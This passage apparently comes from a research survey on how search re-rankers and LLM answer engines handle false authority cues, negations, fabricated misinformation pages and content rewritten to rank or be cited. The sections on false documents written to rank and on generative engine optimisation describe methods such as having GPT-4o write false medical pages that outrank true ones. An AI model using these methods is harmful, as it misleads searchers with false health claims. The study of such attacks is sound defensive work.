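The price-equivalent of the expert claim ranged from 1.6% for Claude Sonnet to 19.8% for GPT-4o. Under a simple model of choice, this figure is the claim's effect divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so Claude Sonnet could respond to the claim and still have a low figure because it was very sensitive to price. It almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%. At equal prices, each of the six models in the main comparison chose the product with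 the expert claim in at least 75% of trials.

A similar audit of a re-ranker could use relevance in place of price. Researchers would add the cue to one passage and compare that passage with increasingly relevant ones until it no longer ranked higher. The result would show how much of a gap in relevance a sentence such as "food safety experts agree on this" can make up for.

### False authority and LLM judges

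Models that judge answers provide a stricter test, because each question has a known correct answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) attached false signs of authority to wrong answers. They compared models that give a verdict directly with models that reason in writing first. Each factual question had ten options. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models.

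| Subject | Without the cue | False authority on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Chemistry | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| History | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Psychology | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Reasoning didn't reliably protect the judges. Averaged over the four subjects, DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.11 in accuracy, half as much as DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. But a smaller reasoning model based on Llama 3.3 lost 0.20, while Llama 3.3 itself lost 0.14. The figures for single models are rough, since the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered maths questions was 0.57 in this experiment and 0.37 in another in the same paper.

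False authority misled these judges mainly about facts. When the task was to choose the answer that people preferred, it made little difference on three of the four datasets, and accuracy rose by 0.08 on the fourth. False claims that most people favoured the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 0.17 to 0.38 on the preference datasets, but by no more than 0.04 on the factual ones.

The transcripts suggest how this can happen. In one chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1 first judged correctly, then expressed doubt and accepted the false citation. Wang and colleagues report that a special system prompt reduced biases by up to 14% on factual questions, but that figure covers several biases, not just authority bias.

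### When deference is reasonable

Giving weight to authority is not always a mistake. People who can't check a claim themselves have good reason to trust a source that is usually right. How much a cue should count depends on how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of accurate pages about food storage say that experts agree, and so do 25% of inaccurate ones. The phrase is then 1.2 times as common on accurate pages, so finding it raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only 55%. If a national food agency's website is ten times as likely to publish a claim when it is true as when it is false, finding the claim there raises the probability from 50% to 91%. The agency's domain is also hard to fake, whereas anyone can write that experts agree.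 As more inaccurate pages include the phrase, its ratio falls towards 1 and may drop below it.

LLMs recognise prominent sources to some extent. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five open models to rank web domains by authority and compared the results with PageRank, a score that rises when other high-scoring pages link to a site. Given only the domain names, the best model produced a ranking that correlated with PageRank at 0.75. Adding text from the pages usually made the rankings worse, although it helped when the models chose between two domains with similar PageRank.

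PageRank is an imperfect measure of reliability, because a popular site can be wrong and a respected specialist blog may have few links. A more direct test is whether choosing sources by authority improves answers. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing high and low PageRank. An LLM scored the pages by relevance, by usefulness for the answer, or by the authority of the web address alone. An answering model then received the one, three or five highest-scoring pages.

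Qwen3 14B answered 58.3% of questions correctly when given all ten pages. When given only the three pages that the LLM had scored highest, it answered 45.0% correctly if the pages were scored by relevance, 66.7% if by usefulness and 75.0% if by authority. Choosing by authority raised accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points across all five models. Yao and colleagues claim that every kind of filtering helped, but their figures show that filtering by relevance lowered accuracy for four of the five models. With only 120 questions, some of those losses may be chance. The researchers also chose subjects on which weak sources often give plausible wrong answers, so authority probably helps less on ordinary questions.

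This relevance filter does the job of an LLM re-ranker, so the result shows what a re-ranker can miss when several pages are on topic but disagree. Deferring to authority made sense here because the signal came from the web address, which a page's author can't change at will, and the answering model had no better way to settle a medical dispute.

A re-ranker needs the same kind of judgement about dates. Wan and colleagues found pages that disagreed about whether Florida panthers were on the brink of extinction. Some described an earlier decline and others a later recovery, so a re-ranker would be right to favour the newer pages. But how long cooked rice keeps doesn't change from year to year, so a newer date on a page about it adds little unless someone has revised the advice.

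Deference becomes an exploitable error when the model could have checked the content, as with a maths problem, or when the author can add the cue with no effort. Jinadu and colleagues add that it is an error when the user has asked for the best match in content, but not when the user wants highly cited work. A venue's prestige is a borderline case, because peer review can catch faults that a title and abstract don't reveal. The mention of experts and the date in the polished rice passage took no effort to add, so a re-ranker has no good reason to raise the passage's score for either. It would have a good reason if the passage named the agency that set the four-day limit and appeared on that agency's own website, provided that the system checked the address instead of trusting the text. Source-reliability weighting builds such checks into the search system.

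## Why false documents can outrank true ones

Suppose someone copies the polished rice passage and changes only the storage time, so that one version gives four days and the other three weeks. BM25 gives both versions the same score because they are equally long and the changed words don't occur in the query. Embedding models and cross-encoders do process the changed words, but both versions answer a question about storage time with a length of time, and they share a topic, a form and nearly all their vocabulary, even though only one is correct.

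Training gives a re-ranker few chances to learn to tell true passages from false ones, because its hard negatives will rarely include a copy of the labelled passage with one fact made false. A model may still have learned some facts in earlier training, which is presumably why the T5 cross-encoder in MacAvaney and colleagues' tests tended to favour true names. A re-ranker might also have learned that answers about fridge storage are usually given in days. This would lower the score of "three weeks", but not of a wrong answer such as "nine days".

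### Noticing a reversed meaning

A re-ranker can't favour a true document over a false version of it unless it detects that their meanings differ. The NevIR test set measures this with about 1,380 pairs of documents that differ only by a negation, such as a box that is locked in one document and unlocked in the other. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a ranker gets credit only if it puts the right document first for both.

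Guessing gets 25% of pairs right. A ranker that ignores the negation does worse than that, because it puts the same document first both times and gets no credit. When van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models, a word-matching method scored 2.0%, and all but one of the embedding models scored below 25%. These are some of their results for re-rankers:

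| Re-ranker | Type | Pairs with both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| RankLlama (7 billion parameters) | Cross-encoder | 31.6% |
| MonoT5-base | Cross-encoder | 34.9% |
| BGE v2-m3 | Cross-encoder | 43.5% |
| MonoT5-3B | Cross-encoder | 50.6% |
| Jina v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Listwise LLM | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | Listwise LLM | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Listwise LLM | 77.3% |

People get all the pairs right. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Jina's has only 278 million parameters but scored twice as high as the larger RankLlama. The researchers suspect that Jina's training data contained more or better examples of negation, but they couldn't check.

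Training on NevIR itself helps. It raised MonoT5-base's accuracy from 34.9% to 71.3%, but also made the model worse at ordinary ranking. The researchers avoided much of that damage by choosing the stopping point by the average of NevIR accuracy and ranking quality on MS MARCO, instead of by NevIR accuracy alone. The model then reached 71.6% on NevIR, and its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage) was 0.30 instead of 0.16. The trained MonoT5 also improved on a different test, with queries that exclude something, such as flowers other than tulips. The embedding model and the listwise LLM did not, so they may have learned patterns specific to NevIR more than negation in general.

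A real list of search results contains more than two documents. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, left the NevIR pairs among the other passages a search had found and re-ranked the top 20. The search alone got both queries right for 10.8% of pairs. Re-ranking with BGE v2-m3 raised this to 43.4%, and re-ranking instead with Qwen3-14B, an LLM that reasoned in writing before grading each passage from 0 to 4, raised it to 59.0%.

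Each of Qwen's grades has a definition, and a 4 means that the passage explicitly meets every condition in the query. For about a fifth of the queries, Qwen gave a 4 to both passages, although their meanings were opposite and only one could fit. The order from the first search then decided which ranked higher. Across all ties, the right passage came first about half the time. When Qwen gave the two passages different grades, it was right in 91.9% of cases. NevIR has been public since 2023, so these models may have seen it in training, which would inflate their scores.

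NevIR is still an easier test than the rice example, because each of its queries determines which document is right and a careful reader needs no outside knowledge. The query *How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge* matches a passage that says four days and one that says three weeks equally well. A re-ranker could score 100% on NevIR and still have no basis for ranking the true rice passage higher.

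### How TREC measures helpful and harmful rankings

TREC's Health Misinformation track tests whether search systems favour correct pages when the query doesn't reveal the answer. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, describe 50 questions about treatments, such as whether to put ice on a burn. The organisers used a credible medical source to decide whether each treatment helps. Systems then searched more than a billion web pages.

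TREC (2021) told its assessors to imagine someone with a medical question and to judge each page on three points:

- *Usefulness.* Does the page contain material that would help to answer the question?
- *Supportiveness.* Does it support the treatment, advise against it or do neither?
- *Credibility.* How trustworthy is the source, in the assessor's expert opinion?

The assessors were not supposed to refer to the official answer while judging. The organisers compared the answers afterwards. A page is correct if it supports a treatment that helps or advises against one that doesn't, and incorrect if it does the reverse.

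They then gave each page a preference value: 7 to 12 for correct pages, 1 to 6 for neutral ones, 0 for useless ones and −1 to −3 for incorrect ones. Within each group, credibility counts for more than usefulness. An incorrect page from an excellent source gets the lowest value, −3, because readers are most likely to believe it. Ordinary relevance grades don't allow for ranking a useless page above an incorrect one, as this scale does.

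These values give two ideal rankings. The helpful one lists all pages with positive values, best first, and the harmful one lists all pages with negative values, worst first. A system's *compatibility* with each is the measure that Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, developed. Pages with equal values can come in any order, so there are usually many equally ideal rankings, and compatibility is the system's similarity to the closest of them. The similarity measure is rank-biased overlap. In the form that *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) gives, it is

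RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · overlap(d) / d, for d = 1 to N

where overlap(d) is the number of pages that appear in the top d places of both rankings. The constant p lies between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the first places.

Suppose that a food agency's page (A) and the home cook's page (B) both give the correct four days, and a third page (H) gives three weeks. The ideal helpful ranking is A, B and the ideal harmful ranking is just H. With p = 0.8 and only three places, the results are:

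| System's ranking | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| A, H, B | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| H, A, B | 0.17 | 0.32 |

A good system has a high first number and a low second one. Both numbers rise if a system moves all three pages up from the bottom of a long list, and both are 0 if it finds none of them.

### Better re-ranking raised both numbers

That happened in 2021, when one team submitted a plain BM25 ranking and two versions re-ranked with T5 models. The table compares these with two systems that also tried to judge correctness.

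| System | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| BM25, re-ranked by a T5 cross-encoder | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| The same, with a second T5 model comparing pairs | 0.203 | 0.168 |
| Separate models for usefulness, supportiveness and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| T5 and a stance model, with questions reworded by hand to fit the correct answer | about 0.298 | about 0.040 |

Of the 41 automatic entries, which had no access to the correct answers, the system in the third row had both the highest helpful compatibility and the highest harmful compatibility. Someone choosing by helpful compatibility alone would have picked the system that ranked harmful pages most prominently.

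The T5 re-rankers raised helpful compatibility more than harmful compatibility, so they may sometimes have been able to tell correct pages from incorrect ones. But the helpful ranking also includes neutral pages, and a re-ranker can raise helpful compatibility by moving those up without judging any claim correctly.

Other results from the same year are less clear. A second team's T5 re-ranking barely changed either number. Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, analysed the parts of their own system (fourth row) and found that monoBERT, a relevance cross-encoder, did best by itself. Its helpful compatibility exceeded its harmful compatibility by 0.053, compared with 0.043 for the best automatic entry. All these averages cover only 32 questions, because the assessors ran out of time for 15 and found no harmful pages for three more. A relevance re-ranker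 can therefore favour correct pages somewhat, but relevance training doesn't guarantee that.

### False documents written to rank

The harmful pages in the TREC collection were ordinary web pages, not written for this test. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* tests false pages that an attacker writes on purpose. In its method, few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP), a language model reads a few existing harmful documents and writes a new one for the target question. The examples can be about the same question or different ones. The attacker needs no access to the ranker.

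The researchers used 22 questions about COVID-19 from the 2020 track and 27 general medical questions from 2021. For each question, they collected up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents from the TREC judgements and added the generated documents. The cross-encoders MonoBERT and MonoT5 and two OpenAI embedding models then ranked them. The main measure, the help-defeat rate, is the share of a question's helpful documents that a generated document outranks.

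When GPT-4o was given examples from other questions, the documents it wrote had an average rate of about 90%, and 97.2% on the 2021 questions with MonoT5. Having GPT-4o argue for the wrong answer without examples did about as well and reached 99.2% with one embedding model. Rewriting or paraphrasing an existing harmful page often gave rates below 50%.

In the test most similar to the two rice passages, GPT-4o reversed the facts in helpful documents. If a ranker ignored the reversal and GPT-4o changed nothing else, each altered document would tie with its original and beat slightly less than half of the helpful documents on average. The altered documents actually beat between 59% and 72% of them on average. The reversal clearly didn't lower their ranking, and GPT-4o's wording probably raised it.

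Some documents the study counts as harmful may not have been. GPT-4o checked whether each document took the intended wrong position and, separately, whether it looked adversarial. The results below are for documents written with examples from other questions.

| Writing model | Questions | Took the wrong position | Not flagged as adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2020 | 67.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2021 | 85.2% | 94.3% |
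| DeepSeek-R1 (14.8 billion parameters) | 2020 | 31.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14.8 billion parameters) | 2021 | 75.1% | 96.5% |

On the 2020 questions, more than two thirds of DeepSeek's documents failed to take the wrong position. These documents would inflate the help-defeat rate if they ranked especially well, but they can't account for most of it. DeepSeek's rates on those questions were at least 94.9%. Even if every document that failed to take the wrong position had outranked every helpful one, the rest must have averaged roughly 84% or more.

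The detection figures are harder to interpret. The 97.9% partly reflects DeepSeek's failures, because a document that doesn't argue for anything false has little to flag. GPT-4o was also the only judge in both checks, and it had written half of the documents in the table.

The study doesn't separate the effect of a document being false from the effect of how it is written. A generated document addresses one question directly, whereas a helpful web page may cover much else. True documents written in the same way might have beaten the web pages just as often, but the study didn't make that comparison. It also didn't test how the false documents would rank in a live search, where they would compete with far more than 20 others.

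### Asking an LLM whether a passage suits the question

The wording of an LLM re-ranker's prompt can affect how it treats false answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B each rate true human-written passages, and the model's own rewrites of them with a false answer inserted, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the prompt asked about general quality, both models rated their own false passages higher. The table shows the results when the prompt instead asked how suitable a passage was for answering the question.

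| Model and dataset | Lead of the true human passage, quality prompt | The same, suitability prompt | Points a false answer cost the model's own rewrite, suitability prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | −0.09 | +0.27 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | −0.06 | +0.40 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | −0.17 | −0.41 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | −0.31 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The suitability prompt made GPT-3.5 favour the true passages on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO. With Llama 2, it produced a tie on MS MARCO, and on Natural Questions it made the model favour its own false passages more strongly than before.

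The last column, calculated from the averages in the paper, compares a model's ratings of its own true and false rewrites, so the writer stays the same and only the answer changes. Both models rated false answers lower. But on Natural Questions, Llama 2 rated its true rewrites 0.56 points above the human originals, and a false answer removed only 0.15 of that, so its false rewrites still scored higher than the originals. With the general quality prompt, a false answer lowered either model's ratings by at most 0.07 points, so a re-ranker told to find "high-quality" passages could barely distinguish true ones from false ones.

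An LLM can most easily recognise a false answer to a question it can already answer correctly. Without any passage, GPT-3.5 answered 44.1% of the Natural Questions sample and 33.1% of the MS MARCO sample correctly in all five attempts. In a related test, it was given a true and a false passage for each MS MARCO question. It used the true one 79% of the time when it could already answer the question and 59.5% when it couldn't. An LLM re-ranker should therefore help least with new or obscure claims, which searchers are also least likely to know about.

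### Leaving truth to a later component

Arguably, none of this is a fault in the re-ranker, because its task is to find passages that address the query, and a separate step can check which of them are true. This separation helps a journalist who wants to find the source of the three-week claim. The journalist needs the false page at the top, and a score that mixed relevance with truth would rank it lower. A developer can also update a separate fact-checker without retraining the re-ranker.

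But the later component can only use the passages it receives. If the language model receives five passages and five false pages outrank the true ones, it never sees the four-day limit. To prevent this, the re-ranker would have to pass on a longer list or include passages that disagree with each other. On an ordinary results page, the later component is the reader, who may not already know the answer.

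A fact-checking component also needs a way to find the correct answer. The best system in the 2021 table relied on people, who reworded each question to match the official answer before the search began. Zhang and colleagues' automatic system used a majority vote among the documents it had found, and consulted a list of credible sites only to break ties. That works if most of the documents are right, but an attacker who adds enough false ones could change the result.

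A stance model that is given the correct answer must still identify whether a page agrees with it. In *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*, Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues (2021) gave the official answers to a stance model trained on news headlines and articles, not medical pages. Re-ranking the top 100 documents by the model's output alone reduced harmful compatibility from 0.145 to 0.126 and helpful compatibility from 0.407 to 0.374. Re-ranking the top 200 reduced harmful compatibility more, to 0.109, and helpful compatibility less, to 0.387.

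Averaging stance, credibility and relevance with equal weights undid most of this. Over the top 100, it left harmful compatibility at 0.139 and helpful compatibility at 0.410. In such an average, a false page's high relevance can offset its low stance score. A component that assesses truth may therefore need to be able to remove a page or move it down regardless of its relevance score.

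## Rewriting a page to rank higher without changing its facts

An author can try to raise a page's rank without writing anything false about its subject. The home cook, for example, could keep the four days and make any of these changes:

- *Rearranging true content.* The cook uses the searcher's question as a title and moves the storage time to the first sentence.
- *Adding true supporting material.* The cook links to the food agency page that sets the four-day limit, or explains why rice should cool quickly.
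- *Adding false claims about the source.* The cook, who has consulted nobody, writes that food safety experts agree, or puts a new date on a page that hasn't changed.

Rearranging a page can help readers find the answer sooner, and a genuine reference lets them check it. An invented endorsement gives them a false reason to trust the page.

Even a change of wording can alter a claim. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies edits by the part of a source they change, the operation they use and the signal they target. It treats making a sentence more confident as a surface change, unless the new sentence also makes a stronger factual claim. The home cook wrote about rice that had cooled on a tray and gone into a tub with a lid. Rewriting this as "Cooked rice keeps for four days" answers the question faster, but it drops both conditions and turns one household's experience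 into a general rule.

Editing becomes deception when it leads readers to believe something false about the subject, the evidence or the author. An invented expert does this even if the page's four-day figure is correct. Motive alone doesn't make an edit deceptive, so a writer can move a true answer to the top of the page purely to gain rank without deceiving anyone. A re-ranker given only the text cannot distinguish deceptive edits from honest ones.

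### Competing against a hidden ranker

Researchers study such editing in ranking competitions. Students write short documents for a query, and a search engine ranks them by an undisclosed method. The students see the ranking and their rivals' documents, then revise their own for the next round. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2020) describes competitions in which documents could have up to 150 words and students earned bonus marks for high ranks.

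Authors in these competitions tend to copy whatever ranked first. Past rankings are their only evidence about the ranker, and the top document is the best available example of what it ranks highly. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, cite an earlier game-theoretic argument for copying. Suppose a page's score rises as it uses more of the query's words, up to some peak, and then falls as the page starts to look stuffed with them. Authors who don't know where the peak lies can try to limit regret, the gap between their result and the best possible one. Copying the previous winner minimises the largest possible regret, so it is a stable strategy for everyone.

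*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) reports the same habit in contests between people, between language models, and between people and models. Over time it makes the documents more alike, and it can also spread features that never helped a page rank. If the polished rice passage ranked first because of its opening, rivals might still copy its sentence about experts.

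Competition is less stable when one page has to rank for several queries. Nachimovsky and Raiber model a page as dividing its content among the queries, with shares that add up to at most 1. The ranker's score for a query peaks when the page devotes a share p to it. With two authors and m queries, where m is more than two, a stable outcome exists only if

p ≤ 1/(m − 1)

For three queries, p can be at most one half. Even at one half, authors who always make their best reply may never settle. In this example from the paper, each triple gives the shares that a page devotes to the three queries:

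| Step | Author A's page | Author B's page | Queries won by the author who revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | – |
| B revises | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 3 |
| A revises | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 |
| B revises | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | 2 |

The last row matches the start, except that the two authors have swapped places and so have the first and third queries, so the cycle can repeat forever. In real competitions, students found it much harder to rank well for several phrasings of the same information need when the ranker was a neural model based on BERT. The BERT model's rankings varied more from one phrasing to another than those of a model with hand-designed features.

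### Automatic rewriting

Goren and Tennenholtz automated the copying. Their program replaces one sentence of a document with a sentence from a document that ranked higher. To train it, they tried many replacements and gave each a score from 0 to 4 for places gained (r) and another for coherence (c). The coherence score was higher when fewer annotators could spot the new sentence. Apart from a tiny smoothing constant, the training label was

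label = 2rc / (r + c)

A replacement sentence that raises the document four places but scores 1 for coherence gets a label of 1.6, which is lower than the 2 given to one that raises it two places and scores 2 for coherence. If every annotator spots the new sentence, the label is 0 no matter how far the document rises.

The program then competed on 15 queries, with five documents in each ranking. Its documents rose from an average rank of 3.13 to 2.67. Without edits, they would have fallen to 3.40 as rivals improved theirs. All were high quality before the edits, and annotators rated 93% as high quality afterwards. The share of relevant documents stayed at 87%. Fifteen queries are too few for a significance test. In an offline comparison on 31 queries, however, the program's revisions ranked significantly better than the students' own, with an average rank of 2.67 against 3.33.

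To preserve quality, the method relies on the new sentence being short and similar to the text around it. It doesn't directly check what the sentence claims, so a "quality preserving" edit can still change the facts. For example, a sentence that gives three weeks could fit smoothly in place of one that gives four days.

In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote whole documents. The researchers prompted it to raise a document's rank while keeping the text very similar to the original, and gave it past rankings as hints about the hidden ranker. They selected two of 192 prompt designs that did well on data from two past competitions. One included pairs of ranked documents, and the other included full ranked lists.

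*Scaled promotion* is the number of places gained as a fraction of the largest possible gain, so a move from fourth to third counts as 0.33. A language model measured faithfulness by checking how many sentences of the new version followed from the original. The researchers divided the result by the original's score when checked against itself, because even an unchanged text doesn't always get a perfect score.

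| Test | Editor | Scaled promotion | Faithfulness to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past competition, LambdaMART ranker | Sentence replacement | 0.309 | 0.786 |
| | GPT-4o, pairs | 0.345 | 0.570 |
| | GPT-4o, lists | 0.315 | 0.616 |
| Past competition, E5 ranker | GPT-4o, pairs | 0.241 | 0.623 |
| | GPT-4o, lists | 0.341 | 0.711 |
| New competition, E5 ranker | GPT-4o, pairs | 0.098 | 0.839 |
| | Students in the same contests | 0.029 | 0.821 |
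| | GPT-4o, lists | 0.050 | 0.875 |
| | Students in the same contests | −0.013 | 0.865 |

With LambdaMART, a ranker that combines hand-designed features, GPT-4o gained little more than the 2020 method and kept much less of the original. Its faithfulness score was 0.57, which Bardas and colleagues call "still quite high", but this means that many sentences contained something the original didn't support. These additions may be true or invented. As a partial check, the researchers compared the rewrites with similar documents in the collection. The rewrites agreed with these documents less than the students' revisions did in the LambdaMART data, but more in the E5 data.

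Gains in rank were much smaller in the new competition, which is the fairer test because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their success in past competitions. Annotators judged 80% of GPT-4o's documents relevant, compared with about 65% of the students', so the rewriting may have made some documents better answers.

Neither study tested a cross-encoder or an LLM re-ranker. But Nachimovsky and colleagues found that a language model editing documents for an LLM ranker succeeded more when both used the same underlying model. An author who correctly guesses which LLM a search system uses may therefore rank higher by writing with it.

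### Editing for answer engines

Some authors want an answer engine to cite their page, which is a different goal from ranking high in a list. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced generative engine optimisation in *GEO* and tested nine edits. For each query, they took Google's top five results and had a language model edit one, chosen at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote an answer from all five sources, with citations.

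They measured visibility by how much of the answer cited a source, with more weight on earlier sentences:

visibility = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The upper sum covers the sentences that cite the source, and the lower one covers the whole answer. |s| is a sentence's length in words, pos(s) is its position in the answer, and n is the answer's number of sentences. In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about 2.1 times as much as the last, if they are the same length. The researchers scaled the results so that all the sources' shares add to 1. They also had GPT-3.5 rate each citation on qualities such as influence and how likely a reader is to click it, and adjusted these ratings to the same scale. The table gives both measures as percentages.

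| Edit | Visibility by words and position | Visibility as rated by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Query keywords added | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Sources cited | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 24.7 |

Adding quotations raised the first measure by 41%, which is the origin of the often-repeated claim that GEO increases visibility by 40%. An authoritative tone raised it by only 10%, which Aggarwal and colleagues don't count as a significant improvement. They conclude that answer engines are fairly robust to persuasive style. The authoritative tone did better in GPT-3.5's ratings, coming third, ahead of citing sources.

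The most successful edits added material, but it is unclear how much of it was true. For example, a page about Swiss chocolate gained 132.4% in visibility after the language model attributed a consumption figure to a survey by a named research group. A page about robots gained 65.5% from a phrase about a "staggering" 70% increase in their use. The paper describes such edits as adding no substantial new information, but readers might rely on both claims. The visibility measures don't depend on whether a survey exists or a figure is correct.

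Since the shares add up to 1, one source can gain only what the others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five sources at once, the source Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% on average, while the top one lost 30.3%. In their tests on Perplexity, a live answer engine, adding quotations raised visibility, measured by words and position, from 24.1 to 29.1, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2.

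The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) rejects the 40% figure as a general claim, because it is the largest relative gain on one measure in one set-up.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

Later tests have mostly been less favourable. *C-SEO Bench*, by Puerto and colleagues (2025), tested such edits across different tasks and subjects, and varied how many competing authors used them. Chen and Koudas (2026), summarising the results in *What Drives AI Citations?*, say that most of the methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimisation still worked.

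In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026), who both work for a GEO company, retested the three most successful additions on ten newer engines. Each engine answered from five supplied sources, one of which was left unchanged, given the addition, or given neutral filler of the same length. The filler separates the effect of a quotation from the effect of a longer page, which the 2023 comparison with unedited pages did not do.

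The next table gives the results in percentage points of an answer's citations. The 2023 column shows the difference between Aggarwal and colleagues' edited and unedited pages.

| Addition | Gain in 2023 | Effect in 2026 | 95% interval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 7.9 | −0.33 | −0.84 to 0.17 |
| Statistics | 5.9 | −0.28 | −0.97 to 0.43 |
| Cited sources | 5.3 | −0.79 | −1.53 to −0.14 |

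None of the additions helped, and cited sources may have done slight harm. Both the engines and the edits had changed since 2023. A language model worked the additions into each page in 2023, whereas a fixed program inserted them in 2026. The later result therefore shows that simple insertions do not help in this set-up, but skilful rewriting could still work. It also shows how small samples can mislead, because on one engine a promising gain from quotations after 41 queries had almost vanished after 100.

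In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report gains from more thorough rewriting. Their system, AutoGEO, compares the most and least visible sources in many answers, has a language model explain the differences, and turns the explanations into rules for rewriting. The researchers claim that it improves visibility by an average of 35.99% on engines built with Gemini, GPT and Claude models, without reducing answer quality.

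One version of AutoGEO also trains a small model with a reward for preserving the page's key points and avoiding contradictions. The training adds this reward to two others, for visibility and for following the rules, so a rewrite can lose a key point and still earn a high total if its visibility rises enough. Goren and Tennenholtz's label is stricter in this respect, since a coherence score of zero makes the whole label zero.

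### How well relevance predicts citation

Some GEO tools score a page without using a query. Bajemon and Rochet built a score of this kind from features such as statistics, quotations and variety of vocabulary. They used Spearman's correlation to compare how the score ranked the five sources with how citation share ranked them. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. With five sources, swapping two neighbours in one of two matching rankings lowers it to 0.9, and swapping the first and fourth lowers it to 0.1.

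The score's average correlation with citation was 0.114 on seven engines and 0.118 on three more. A more flexible model with the same features did no better. A score that ignores the query ranks any two pages in the same order for every question, so it must be wrong for some questions when the better page depends on the question. A cross-encoder, which uses the query, reached 0.388 without any training on citations.

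In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026), the same researchers tested more models on these engines' answers, using 229 queries and again five supplied sources.

| Predictor | Correlation with citation share |
|---|---|
| Order of the sources in the prompt | 0.131 |
| BM25 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.341 |
| BGE v2-m3 | 0.412 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 8 billion | 0.449 |
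| Qwen3-Reranker, 4 billion | 0.452 |
| The 4-billion model after training to predict citations | 0.542 |
| Best general decision model, 27 billion | 0.578 |
| Other engines' citations for the same query | 0.704 |

Open re-rankers predict citations moderately well. Their top choice was the most cited source in 42% to 50% of cases, compared with 23% for a random choice. The engines' citations matched one another much more closely than they matched any re-ranker's choices, so they share patterns that the re-rankers' relevance scores miss. Extra training on citations predicted by two other models closed part of this gap.

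A correlation of 0.452 doesn't mean that re-rankers caused the citations, since no engine in this experiment searched or re-ranked anything. The answering models and the re-rankers could agree because both favour passages that answer the question.

### Editing on the live web

Chen and Koudas studied engines that run searches. For 90 days they sent commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through their APIs, collecting 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. One set of questions, written for a US fibre internet provider, covered home internet, and a smaller set covered business software.

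The pages Chen and Koudas examined contain many of the features that GEO consultants recommend, such as blocks of frequently asked questions (FAQs), summary boxes, author details and machine-readable labels. In the home internet data, pages with these features received more citations. But popular websites also use some of these features more. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites, compared with 23% in the least-cited quarter, so Chen and Koudas also compared pages within the same website.

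| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All four differences across websites were statistically significant, but none of those within a website were. The only page features with a robust link to citations were measures of how well the page matched the questions. Pages had 15.5% more citations when their best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation more closely, and 14.1% more when their title did. These are associations, because Chen and Koudas did not edit the pages, and pages on the same website can differ in other ways.

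On this evidence, adding an FAQ block seems not worth the effort. Rearranging the home cook's passage so that its title and one paragraph answer the question directly might help. Copying the question word for word matters less for ChatGPT, which rewrote each question into about four new searches and kept only 43% of its words. Its searches for the same question overlapped by only 2.7% between two runs on the same day.

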